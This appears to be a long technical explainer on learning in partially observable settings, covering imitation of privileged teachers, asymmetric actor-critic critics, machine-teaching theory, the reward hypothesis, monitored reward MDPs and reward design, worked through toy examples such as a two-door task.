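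3. When the search ends, the leading side is correct with probability 0.64 / 0.68 = 16/17. Opening that door earns 16/17 − 1/17 = 0.882 on average.
4. The expected score is 0.882 − 0.294 = 0.588, or about 0.59.

Stopping at a lead of one would earn 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and waiting for a lead of three would earn about 0.48. Comparing opening with looking again at each lead shows that no other rule does better than opening at a lead of two. At a lead of one, opening earns 0.6 and looking again is worth 0.688. At a lead of two, opening earns 0.882 and looking again is worth 0.803. From a lead of three, complete certainty would add only 0.03 to the score, less than the 0.1 deducted for each look. The highest attainable score is therefore 0.588.

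The teacher still earns 1, and an agent that copies the teacher still earns 0. But no agent can now reach a pass mark of 0.9, which the best agent could reach when looks were reliable.

The agent can get 0.588 by remembering only which side is ahead and by how much, rather than its whole history. If it remembers only the latest reading, the best it can get is 0.5, by opening a door after one look.

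### What an agent learns by copying

To make an agent copy a teacher, the designer usually trains it to give a high probability to whatever the teacher does. The standard loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π(a | h) over the teacher's actions a. Write π_T(a | s) for the teacher's probability of action a in state s. The loss at history h is then

L(h) = −Σₛ Pr(s | h) Σₐ π_T(a | s) log π(a | h).

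By the same-history constraint, log π(a | h) does not depend on s. The sum over states therefore applies only to the teacher's part:

L(h) = −Σₐ π̄(a | h) log π(a | h), where π̄(a | h) = Σₛ Pr(s | h) π_T(a | s).

Gibbs' inequality implies that this loss is smallest when π equals π̄. An agent that minimizes the loss when copying a better-informed teacher therefore averages the teacher's action probabilities over the states its history leaves possible, weighted by how probable those states are. Weihs and colleagues prove this under the name *policy averaging*. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) proves a closely related result.

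With two doors, the average is "left" half the time, "right" half the time and "look" never. An agent that follows this average has a loss of 0.69, compared with 1.20 if it opened the left door 90 per cent of the time. Giving any probability to looking also raises the loss, because the teacher has no reason to look in either state. More demonstrations only bring the agent closer to opening doors at random.

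The *imitation gap* is the loss that remains when the agent copies the teacher as well as it can. Here it is 1, the difference between the teacher's score and the copy's. Missing information accounts for 0.1 of this, since no policy for the agent can score above 0.9, and copying accounts for the other 0.9. Weihs and colleagues apply the term to the difference between the two policies rather than between their scores.

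The proof assumes that the agent can represent every policy that depends on its history, that training finds the minimum, and that the mix of training states is fixed. It also depends on the choice of loss. With a squared-error loss on a steering angle, the agent learns the mean angle, so if the teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the agent drives straight at it.

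Averaging does more damage when the agent repeats it at every step. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor of squares numbered from −N to N, with the goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and can see i squares in each direction. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. An agent trained to imitate the teacher goes left or right at random at every step until it sees an end. With N = 10 and i = 1, the teacher takes 10 steps. An agent that picks a direction and turns back if it finds the wrong end takes 19 on average. The imitating agent takes 91 on average, 81 of them before it sees either end.

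Copying does much less harm when the history nearly reveals the state. Suppose the agent gets a free clue to the prize's position that is right with probability q, and can still take a reliable look that reduces its reward by 0.1. The copy opens the door the clue names with probability q, so it is correct with probability q² + (1 − q)² and earns (2q − 1)². The best policy either always opens that door and earns 2q − 1, or looks and earns 0.9.

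| Accuracy of the free clue | Score of the copy | Attainable score | Lost by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent can reproduce the teacher exactly. Warrington and colleagues prove that copying an optimal teacher gives an optimal policy for the agent if the agent can reproduce every optimal teacher exactly, the policy classes are expressive enough and the updates are exact. They call tasks that meet the first condition *identifiable* and consider that condition unlikely to hold in practice.

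Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state a similar condition in terms of probabilities. Once the student's observation is known, the rest of the teacher's observation must make no difference to the teacher's action. They also cite a bound on how much return is lost through imperfect copying:

V_T − V_S ≤ 2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)².

V_T and V_S are the expected returns of the teacher and student, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and ε limits the average mismatch between the teacher's and student's action probabilities. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 28 times R_max. This upper limit does not rule out a large loss from a small mismatch, but it also does not show that such a loss occurs.

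### Changing the teacher

Warrington and colleagues attribute the failure to a teacher that ignores what the agent cannot see. They show this in two small grid worlds where each action gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives 20, and hitting a hazard gives −100. In Frozen Lake, the agent's image does not show where the weak ice is. The teacher knows where it is and can cross safely, but the agent should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, the agent can press a button to reveal the information it needs, but the teacher already has that information and never needs to press it.

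| | Frozen Lake | Tiger Door |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with full information | 10.66 | 6 |
| Agent that copies this teacher | −26.6 | −54 |
| Best policy for the agent | 4 | 2 |

Their remedy is to train the teacher for the reward its copy would earn instead of the reward the teacher earns. The algorithm, adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), repeatedly collects runs, adjusts the teacher to increase the reward of the averaged policy π̄, and trains the agent to copy the adjusted teacher. In the two-door task with reliable looks, this would produce a teacher that looks before opening the correct door. The teacher's score would fall from 1 to 0.9, and the copy's would rise from 0 to 0.9.

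Warrington and colleagues prove that an exact version of the procedure converges to an optimal policy for the agent. The proof assumes that some teacher's averaged policy is optimal for the agent and that the agent can represent the averaged policies. The first assumption can easily fail. For example, if the teacher's only input is the position of the prize, its actions cannot depend on whether the agent has already looked. The teacher must then look with the same probability at every step, and an agent that copies it can earn at most about 0.47.

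When looks are unreliable, the teacher has to give up even more. The copy learns the average of the teacher's actions, so for it to always open the left door when left leads by two, the teacher must always do so too. That includes the one case in 17 where the teacher knows the prize is on the right. The teacher also needs a record of the readings, since it has to follow them instead of the prize.

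Another way to change the teacher is to penalise it for behaviour that the student cannot match. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), by the same researchers as *RAIL*, describes such a method, SITT, which reduces the teacher's reward by α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are equal.

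For a teacher that opens the correct door at once and a student that guesses, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. This teacher scores 1 − 0.69α, while one that looks first, with a student that does the same, scores 0.9, so looking first scores higher once α exceeds about 0.14. If looks are only 80 per cent reliable, a teacher that follows the agent's best rule scores 0.59, and α must be at least 0.59 before this rule beats opening the correct door at once. A value of α that works in one version of the task can therefore fail in another, which fits Mammadov and colleagues' complaint that α is difficult to tune.

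RAIL restricts the teacher's input and does not change the reward. It learns a common code for the teacher's and the student's observations and trains the teacher's policy on it. The code is intended to keep only the information that both observations contain. Training on the teacher's reward does not adjust the code. If it did, Mammadov and colleagues explain, the teacher's private information would return to the code, because that information raises the teacher's reward.

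When the designer cannot change the teacher, Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, can set how much the agent copies the teacher in each state. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures the divergence d between this policy and the teacher. The copying loss gets the weight w = e^(−αd), where α is not the same as SITT's, and an ordinary reward-based loss gets the weight 1 − w. Before a look, d is log 2, so α = 4 would give copying a weight of 1/16 and the agent would learn almost entirely from reward. After a reliable look, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher, so d falls to zero and the agent learns only by copying.

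ADVISOR needs rewards during training. Demonstrations alone give the agent no evidence of the penalty for looking, because the demonstrators never look. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the designer supplies a prior that assigns probabilities to possible penalties for exploring. With two doors and reliable looks, the agent should look if the expected penalty under that prior is less than 1.

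### Giving the state only to the critic

Copying uses the designer's knowledge to choose the agent's actions, but training can also use it just to judge them. In *actor-critic* learning, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates value, meaning the total reward still to come. After each step, training compares the result with the critic's estimates:

δ = r + γ V(next) − V(now).

Actions followed by a high δ become more likely, and those followed by a low δ less likely. The agent does not use the critic after training, so a designer can give the critic the state while the actor gets only observations. This is called *asymmetric* actor-critic learning. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) is an early example in which the actor receives images.

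A critic that receives only the state can mislead the actor. Suppose an agent facing the two doors looks in 5 per cent of runs and then opens the correct door. In the other runs it opens a door at random. Its average score is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and a state-only critic trained with the rule above converges to this value for both positions of the prize.

Looking does not move the prize, so the critic's estimate is the same before and after, and δ for looking is always −0.1. For opening a door at random, δ averages 0 − 0.045 = −0.045. Training therefore makes looking rarer, although looking is worth 0.9 and opening at random is worth 0. Training would push an agent towards looking only if it already looked in more than one run in nine. A critic that receives the history would estimate 0.045 before the look and 1 after it, so δ for looking would be −0.1 + 1 − 0.045 = 0.855.

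Baisero and Amato analyse the problem in general. What the agent does next depends on its history, and the state does not reveal that history. They prove three things about a state-only critic whose estimates do not depend on the time step:

- When the policy depends on the history, the value of a state is generally not well defined. It would require a probability for each history given the state, across histories of every length, and no such distribution exists.
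- Even when the value is well defined, it is generally biased, meaning that its average over the states a history leaves possible differs from the value of that history. Two histories can give the agent the same beliefs about the state and still lead it to act differently.
- The value is unbiased if the policy uses only the latest observation and each observation corresponds to exactly one state. In that case the agent effectively observes everything.

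Baisero and Amato place the 2017 robot tasks in this last category because each image shows nearly the whole workspace. They also expect a state-only critic to help when a task is almost fully observable.

Their solution is a critic V(h, s) that takes both the history and the state. They prove that V(h) is the average of V(h, s) over the possible states, for any policy and any task, so using V(h, s) does not bias the direction in which training changes the policy, though it can add noise. For example, if an agent that has not looked opens the left door 90 per cent of the time, V(h, s) is 0.8 when the prize is on the left and −0.8 when it is on the right, while V(h) is 0 in both cases.

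They tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. The state-only critic was competitive in one task. In the others, it failed, settled on worse behaviour or became unstable. The critic with both inputs was among the best in all eight tasks, and in two of them it was the only one with which the agent learned the task. Those two tasks closely resemble the two-door problem. The agent must visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven, and a state-only critic gives the fork the same value whether or not the agent has made the visit.

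V(h) is already what training needs, so it is less obvious why adding the state should help. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state works as a hint that makes it easier for the critic to extract beliefs from a long history. They conjecture that a state drawn at random from the agent's beliefs would work as well as the true one.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a different explanation, which applies to agents that keep only a summary z of their history. Two histories that lead to different beliefs can have the same summary, which the paper calls *aliasing*. In the two-door example, an agent that remembers only its latest reading has this problem. If that reading was "left", the full history might contain one more "left" reading than "right", which gives the left door a probability of 0.8, or equal numbers of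 each, which gives it a probability of 0.5.

Aliasing is a problem because the critic learns from its own later estimates, which works properly only if its input contains everything relevant to what comes next. The input z alone may not contain all of this, but the state s and z together do, because once the position of the prize is known, earlier readings add no information about future ones. Lambrechts and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error after finite training for a critic that receives only z and for one that receives both s and z. The bound for the critic without s has extra terms that depend on the difference between the belief given the history and the belief given z. These terms disappear when the critic also receives s.

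*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for another training method, in which the agent imitates its past actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. It proves that the value estimates used for the weighting should depend on the state.

The Lambrechts result assumes finite sets of states, actions, observations and summaries, a critic that is linear in given features, and a similarly simple policy. It does not directly cover the deep neural networks used in most applications. It also compares upper bounds, so it gives a reason to expect faster learning but does not guarantee it in every task. If z already contains the full belief, the extra terms vanish and this argument for an asymmetric critic no longer applies. The critic never raises the attainable score, so the agent that remembers only its latest reading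 is still limited to 0.5.

### What privileged information saves in training

The attainable score does not depend on how hard the best policy is to find. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) gives the usual reason to use a privileged teacher, which is that an agent learning from rare rewards alone often needs an impractical amount of experience to learn how to gather information.

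Poisoned Doors, an example from Weihs and colleagues, shows how much a teacher can help an agent and how that help can be lost. The agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a ten-digit code, which uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2 and is the same in every run. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen anew for each run, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. The best the agent can do is learn the code and get a reward of 1 every time.

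An agent that enters codes at random needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts on average to find the right one. A teacher who knows only the code can demonstrate it in a single run, and an agent that copies this teacher gets a reward of 1. If the teacher also knows which door gives a reward of 2, it opens that door and never enters the code. An agent that copies this teacher then picks one of the three other doors at random and loses 0.67 on average.

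Both facts are privileged, but the code stays the same and can become part of the agent's policy, whereas the position of the good door changes and never appears in the agent's history. The more knowledgeable teacher is worse for this agent. Weihs and colleagues add that imitation followed by reward-based training is worse here than reward-based training alone, because the agent must first unlearn its habit and then still find the code by chance.

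Proofs about how much training an agent needs are narrower than this example might suggest. Warrington and colleagues' convergence theorems assume unlimited exact updates and do not give the number of runs needed. Lambrechts and colleagues' bounds cover finite training, but for critics, not for copying a teacher. Lambrechts and colleagues also describe a 2024 proof by Cai and colleagues that an actor-critic method with access to the state can learn from a limited number of samples. That method builds a model of the environment and approximates the agent's beliefs. The proof also covers exploration, so it does not assume that the training data already include the situations a good policy would meet. It applies to runs of fixed length with finite sets of states and observations, and it does not compare the method with one that lacks access to the state.

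Privileged information can also be less than the full state. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) uses a version of the POMDP in which the state produces information i, which is available in training, and i produces the observation. This assumes that the observation contains no information about the state beyond what is in i. The assumption holds if i is a simulator's list of object positions and the observation is a picture drawn from that list, but fails if the picture also shows something the list omits. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) likewise considers critics that receive privileged signals instead of the full state.

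These results can help a designer choose between copying a teacher and direct reinforcement learning. How well a copy can score depends on how well the agent's history predicts the teacher's actions. Direct reinforcement learning can approach the best attainable score, but it may need far too many runs to get close. With a free clue that is 99 per cent accurate, a copy loses only 0.02, so copying is the better choice if exploration would take many runs. A copy loses 0.90 when there is no clue, and even slow learning from reward will eventually overtake it.

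Warrington and colleagues give similar practical advice. If a teacher or demonstrations already exist, they would try copying them first, though they warn that this can fail catastrophically. If the observations are small and no reliable teacher is available, they expect direct reinforcement learning to work well. They recommend adapting the teacher when the agent's observations are large, such as camera images, and a compact description of the state is available during training.

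## Mathematical results on teaching by examples and rewards

In Poisoned Doors, the designer knows a ten-digit code made up of 0s, 1s and 2s, and how quickly the agent learns it depends on how the designer teaches it. A single demonstration gives the agent the code. A reward for only the complete code leaves the agent guessing for tens of thousands of attempts. If each correct digit earns a reward, the agent can enter ten 0s, then ten 1s, and get the code right on its third attempt, because any position that earned no reward either time must be a 2.

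Examples and rewards are two ways to pass on knowledge, and theorists have mostly studied them separately. They have studied how few examples a well-informed teacher needs, which goals a reward can express, and what an agent can learn from receiving a reward.

### How few examples can teach a rule

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of choosing examples for a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the threshold are labeled positive, and those below it are labeled negative. Suppose the true threshold is 0.3 and the permitted error is 0.01.

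A learner given random examples needs on the order of 100, because only then is the nearest example on each side of the threshold about 0.01 away on average. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining interval each time by asking about its midpoint. After seven questions the interval is 1/128 long, or about 0.008, so any threshold inside it is within 0.01 of the true one. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs two examples, 0.29 labelled negative and 0.31 labelled positive, because every threshold that fits both is within 0.01 of the true one.

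For an error of 0.001, a learner given random examples needs about 1,000 of them and a learner that chooses which examples to ask about needs about 10, but a teacher still needs only two.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turn this into a general measure. A *concept* is a rule that labels every instance positive or negative, and C is the set of concepts the learner considers possible. A teaching set for a concept c is a set of labelled examples that c fits and no other concept in C does. The *teaching dimension* is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest concept:

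TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over teaching sets T for c of |T|).

This definition requires the learner to identify the concept exactly. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) points out that the teaching dimension is infinite if the threshold can be any real number, because infinitely many thresholds fit between any two examples. Two examples are enough if the teacher tolerates a small error or if the only possible thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and so on.

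The teaching dimension depends on the hardest concept to teach, so a single concept can make it large. For example, a floor might have 100 tiles and at most one trap. The teacher can teach that tile 17 is the trap by showing only that tile, but has to show all 100 tiles to teach that there is no trap, because any tile left out might be the trap. The teaching dimension is therefore 100. If the learner already knows that there is exactly one trap, it falls to 1. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is one less than the number of concepts, which is the largest it can be, removing a single concept reduces it to 1.

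The same floor is easy to learn approximately without a teacher, because a learner that assumes there is no trap is wrong about at most one tile in 100. A rule with a large teaching dimension can therefore still be easy to learn well enough for use.

All these results assume that some concept in C fits every true label. This assumption fails when the labels depend on something the learner does not observe. If the trap moves between runs, tile 17 is sometimes a trap and sometimes harmless, so no rule about tile numbers fits both labels.

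### When the examples are a code for the answer

A learner that expects help can learn from fewer examples. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, observe that in a task like the one with the tiles, a helpful teacher would show the trap if there was one. A learner that assumes this can conclude, after being shown one harmless tile, that there is no trap.

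Teacher and learner could also cheat by agreeing beforehand that the teacher will show the number at half the threshold. For a threshold of 0.4, the teacher shows 0.2 with the correct label, negative, and the learner doubles the number without using the label. A learner unaware of the agreement could infer only that the threshold is above 0.2. Researchers call such an agreement *collusion*. If a theory allowed it, almost any concept would count as teachable with one example, whatever its structure.

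Goldman and Kearns exclude collusion by requiring the examples to work for every learner whose answer fits them. This also rules out the sensible inference about the tiles. *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993) instead pairs the teacher with a particular learner. As Zilles and colleagues restate the paper's rule, that learner must still give the right answer if someone adds correctly labelled examples to the teacher's set.

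The halving code breaks this rule:

1. For a threshold of 0.4, the teacher shows 0.2, negative. Adding 0.3, negative, is legitimate because 0.3 is also below 0.4. The learner must still answer 0.4.
2. For a threshold of 0.6, the teacher shows 0.3, negative. Adding 0.2, negative, is legitimate too. The learner must still answer 0.6.
3. The learner now has the same two examples in both cases and would have to give two different answers.

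The inference about the tiles passes this test. Showing more harmless tiles does not change the learner's answer of "no trap", and if there is a trap, the teacher shows it. A real-valued threshold also becomes teachable with a single example. The teacher shows the threshold itself, labelled positive, and the learner answers with the smallest number it has seen labelled positive. Adding correct examples never changes that answer, because every number below the threshold is labelled negative.

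Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, show that the rule amounts to requiring that no two concepts both fit their combined teaching sets. They also argue that the rule may be too weak. In their example, the possible concepts are the pairs {0, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 0}. A teacher can identify each pair by always showing its first member or by always showing its second. Both conventions satisfy the rule, but "1 belongs" means {1, 2} under the first and {0, 1} under the second, so the learner has to know which is in use. Fallat and colleagues propose a stricter rule under which, for a finite set of concepts, no other teacher may use the same collection of teaching sets.

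A learner that assumes its examples were chosen to help it can be misled when they were not. If the tile task has a trap and the one tile shown is picked at random, that tile is harmless 99 times out of 100, and the learner then wrongly concludes that the floor is safe. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) warns that the benefit of teaching can disappear when the teaching differs from what the learner assumes.

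### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

So far the teacher has known how the learner draws conclusions. Zhu and colleagues show how much depends on this with a learner that fits a line through the origin, y = θx, where θ should be 1. For ordinary least squares, the example x = 1, y = 1 is enough. Ridge regression, a common variant, pulls its estimate towards zero. From a single example it learns

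θ = xy / (x² + λ),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. With λ = 1, the honest example gives θ = 0.5. A teacher who knows λ can compensate by showing the false value y = 2, which gives exactly 1. But if λ is really 2, the same example gives 2/3.

A teacher who can ask what the learner now predicts at x = 1 can infer from the answer, 2/3, that λ is 2. Showing the same example again will then bring the estimate to (2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 1. Real answers are noisier, so the teacher may need to ask several times. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher who doesn't know λ cannot teach the target exactly with any finite set of examples prepared in advance.

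Some of a teacher's mistakes about the learner matter much more than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that keeps a score for each hypothesis and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. The learner picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to its score. If the teacher's estimate of every starting score is within 20 per cent of the true value, the paper's upper bound on the final error is 1.5 times the target.

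Devidze and colleagues find no such protection against mistakes about η, the learning rate. Suppose there are two hypotheses with equal starting scores, and the teacher believes η is 0.9. After two examples against the wrong hypothesis, the teacher calculates that the learner will choose it about 1 per cent of the time and stops. If η is actually 0.1, the wrong hypothesis still has 81 per cent of its starting score, and the learner chooses it 45 per cent of the time. They prove that for any size of mistake about η, there are tasks in which the final error is at least one half. This is a worst-case result and doesn't predict the error in ordinary tasks. In their experiments, teaching failed mainly because the teacher stopped too early, and they suggest that the teacher should decide when to stop by measuring the learner's actual progress.

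*Teaching a black-box learner*, by Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, considers a teacher who knows even less, neither how the learner represents the instances nor which concepts it considers. If the two never interact, the teacher can do no better than give random examples. In the threshold task, 0.29 and 0.31 are a good pair only for a learner that treats them as neighbours. With interaction, the teacher can efficiently find a set of examples provably close to the best one. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) similarly have the teacher set exams for a learner that uses different features from the teacher's.

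A teacher of a language-model agent has to know the agent's harness as well as its model. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) defines the learner as the model and harness together and lets the teacher run diagnostic tasks before writing its lessons. The assumption that learners reason without mistakes may also fail for these agents. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) drops this assumption and studies which examples work for a learner that sometimes misjudges whether a concept fits them.

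### Goals stated over what the designer observes

A designer who teaches by reward has to turn a goal into numbers. The *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions a goal must meet to be expressed this way.

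They define a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and distinguish two kinds. *Subjective goals* compare histories of the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent could in principle compute the reward itself. *Objective goals* compare histories of the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never observes, so someone has to send the agent its reward. In the two-door task, "open a door after looking" is a subjective goal, while "open the door with the prize behind it" is an objective goal for an agent that neither gets to look nor is told the result.

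Their main theorem covers both versions. If the preferences satisfy five axioms, there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step t such that the value u of a history satisfies

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The converse also holds. Four of the axioms are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

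For objective goals, r and γ can depend on anything the designer observes. If the designer sees the full state of a POMDP, the theorem gives a reward over states and actions. The designer applies the discount before sending the reward, so the agent still receives a single number per step.

Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. A company that wants its taxis to earn as much as possible while keeping expected damage below a limit may prefer one option to another, then reverse that preference when each is mixed with the same third option, which the axioms forbid. Another such goal is for the agent to press different buttons in two rooms. Pressing red in the second room is good after blue in the first and bad after red, so no fixed reward for "red in the second room" works. Bowling and colleagues expect that goals of this kind can still fit the axioms if the designer's observations include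 a suitable record, in this case of the first button pressed.

The theorem guarantees that a reward exists, but not that the agent can earn much of it. A designer who sees the prize can write a consistent reward for opening the correct door, but an agent that cannot see the prize will still earn 0 on average.

### How a hidden reward acts on the agent

When the reward depends on the hidden state s, the agent's choices can respond only to R(h, a), the average reward given its history:

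r(s, a) = R(h, a) + ε.

The remainder ε averages zero for every history and action. The policy chooses a from h alone, so it cannot time its actions to when ε is high. The expected total reward is therefore the same whether the designer gives r(s, a) or R(h, a), and two hidden rewards with the same R(h, a) rank all policies in the same order.

This can change what the agent learns from a penalty. If the moving floor tile that deducts ten points is one of 20, each tile the agent crosses reduces its expected score by 0.5. Training cannot teach the agent to avoid the trap, but it will teach it to take routes with fewer tiles, which may look like caution to an observer.

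The noise also makes learning slow. Imagine a closed box that contains a reward of 10 in one run out of ten and is otherwise empty. Opening it has

- a mean reward of 0.1 × 10 = 1
- a variance of 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, and so a standard deviation of 3
- a standard error of 3/√n after n trials.

The agent needs 3,600 trials to estimate the mean to within 0.1 at two standard errors, since 2 × 3/√3,600 = 0.1. It needs about that much precision to tell whether the box is better than an alternative that always gives a reward of 0.9. If the designer gave a reward of 1 every time the agent opened the box, one trial would be enough, and the ranking of policies would not change. To do this, the designer has to know how probable each state is given the agent's history.

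The calculation changes if the agent receives the reward while it can still act on it. Suppose the box keeps its contents for a run of 20 openings. An agent that never learns what it earned should open the box every time, for an average total of 20, against 18 from the sure alternative. An agent that does receive its reward can open the box once and switch to the sure alternative unless it got 10. One run in ten then yields 200, and the others yield 19 × 0.9 = 17.1, for an average of about 35. Because the reward now also serves as an observation, a designer who replaced it with a steady 1 would remove information along with the noise. The agent's best average would then fall back to 20, as it would if the designer left the box alone but tested the agent without showing it any rewards.

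### Rewards the agent does not see

In the box example, the agent either always sees its reward or never does. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies the cases in between, using a model called the *monitored Markov decision process*. The agent observes the state, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent receives the numerical reward or only a symbol meaning "unobservable". Rewards the agent does not see still count towards its true score. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button that turns monitoring on but lowers its score.

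This breaks a standard way of exploring, in which an optimistic agent assumes that an untried action is as good as it could be. Normally the agent tries the action, observes a smaller reward than it assumed, and lowers its estimate. *Beyond Optimism* gives the example of a grid with a small coin, a large coin further away, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible. The optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and collects the nearer, smaller one. It observes no reward, so it doesn't lower its estimate and keeps collecting the small coin.

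Adding visible rewards elsewhere does not solve the problem. In a variant of the grid, every empty tile gives a visible penalty proportional to its distance from the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner. To discover the policy that earns the most in later runs without the button, the agent has to press the button first, which lowers its score in that run.

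If no action ever makes the reward visible, exploration cannot help. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a task "hopeless" when, for example, its rewards are never observable. The reason is that the same-history constraint from the previous section also applies to whole tasks. Two tasks that differ only in a reward the agent never observes produce identical histories, so training leads to the same policies in both, even if the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

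*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore replaces optimality with *minimax-optimality* when some rewards may never be observable. The agent aims for the best score it can guarantee under the least favourable values of those rewards. If one door is known to give a reward of 0.5 and another gives an unobservable reward between −1 and 1, the minimax choice is the first door. This is a sensible fallback, but it depends on the bounds. If the designer can truthfully tell the agent that the hidden reward is never below 0.6, the agent should switch to the second door without any new observations. The guarantee also assumes that the agent observes the state, but many agents that can't observe some rewards can't observe parts of the state either.

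### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

Even a designer who can state the goal exactly, and whose agent sees every reward, may do better by rewarding something other than that goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) calls this choice the *reward design problem* and credits it to Singh and colleagues. Bowling and colleagues also cite Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) for the distinction between a designer with a goal and an agent with a reward. The problem consists of a true reward r\*, an environment, a set of *proxy rewards* the designer could write, and a description of how the agent would behave under each. Let J(r̃) be the true reward the agent earns when the designer gives it the proxy r̃. The designer wants the proxy with the highest J.

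If r\* is one of the options, the best proxy is at least as good as r\*. If the agent always found the best policy for whatever reward it received, no other reward could do better than r\*. So another reward can do better only because of the agent's limits.

In the two-door task with reliable looks, an agent that considers only its next step opens a door at random, because opening a door is worth 0 and looking is worth −0.1. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each look, looking is worth 0.1, so the agent looks first. It then opens the correct door, because that is worth 1 and another look is worth only 0.1. But with the same bonus and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that plans the whole run looks 99 times and opens the door on the last step.

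| | True score without the bonus | True score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that considers only the next step | 0 | 0.9 |
| Agent that plans all 100 steps | 0.9 | −8.9 |

A bonus for only the first look would give 0.9 for both agents. To see that this restriction matters, the designer has to know or guess how the agent plans, just as a teacher using examples has to know λ. A reward that suited an agent can be harmful after the agent is upgraded.

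No reward can raise the score above 0.9, the highest attainable. Changing the reward can make up for short-sighted planning or a slow search. It helps with missing information only if the agent could have obtained that information and the new reward leads it to do so.

### A written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

So far the designer has known the true reward precisely. More often the designer writes down something that seems to work and leaves out situations that did not come to mind. *Inverse Reward Design* has the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true one instead of as the goal itself. The agent computes

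Pr(r\* | r̃, M) ∝ Pr(r̃ | r\*, M) · Pr(r\*),

where r̃ is the written reward and M is the environment the designer had in mind. The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) formulates it, is that designers are likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour by their own standards in the training environment.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for mazes with grey and black tiles. It subtracts 1 for each step and an extra 5 for each black tile, and nothing else. The agent later encounters a maze in which crossing a red tile would save five steps. Read literally, the reward has no penalty for red tiles, so the agent should cross.

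If black tiles were harmless, the written penalty would have caused pointless detours in the training mazes, so its presence is good evidence that black tiles are bad. But those mazes contained no red tiles. The designer would have been equally likely to write this reward whether red was harmless or deadly, so it provides no evidence about red, and the agent must rely on its prior. If the prior gives a 10 per cent chance that red carries a penalty of 100, the expected gain from crossing is 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5, and the agent should go round. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected gain is 4. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests planning to avoid states where the agent's estimates of the reward vary widely, and an agent that does so might go round even in the 1 per cent case.

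The result depends on a prior that someone has to supply, and a very cautious prior will make the agent avoid every harmless novelty. The agent also has to be able to tell red from grey. If its camera shows them as the same shade, it will treat the red tile as familiar and cross it.

The most dangerous mistake is to assume that the designer considered something they actually overlooked. If one training maze contained a red tile and the designer didn't notice it, the agent will take the missing penalty as evidence that red is safe. The method protects against situations absent from the training environment, but not against those the designer overlooked in it.

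*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the written reward, or proxy, is statistically independent of the environment in which the agent acts once the true reward is fixed. This assumption fits a designer who writes a reward without knowing where the agent will run, but not one who watches the agent there and corrects the reward after each failure, because the corrected reward then contains information about the environment.

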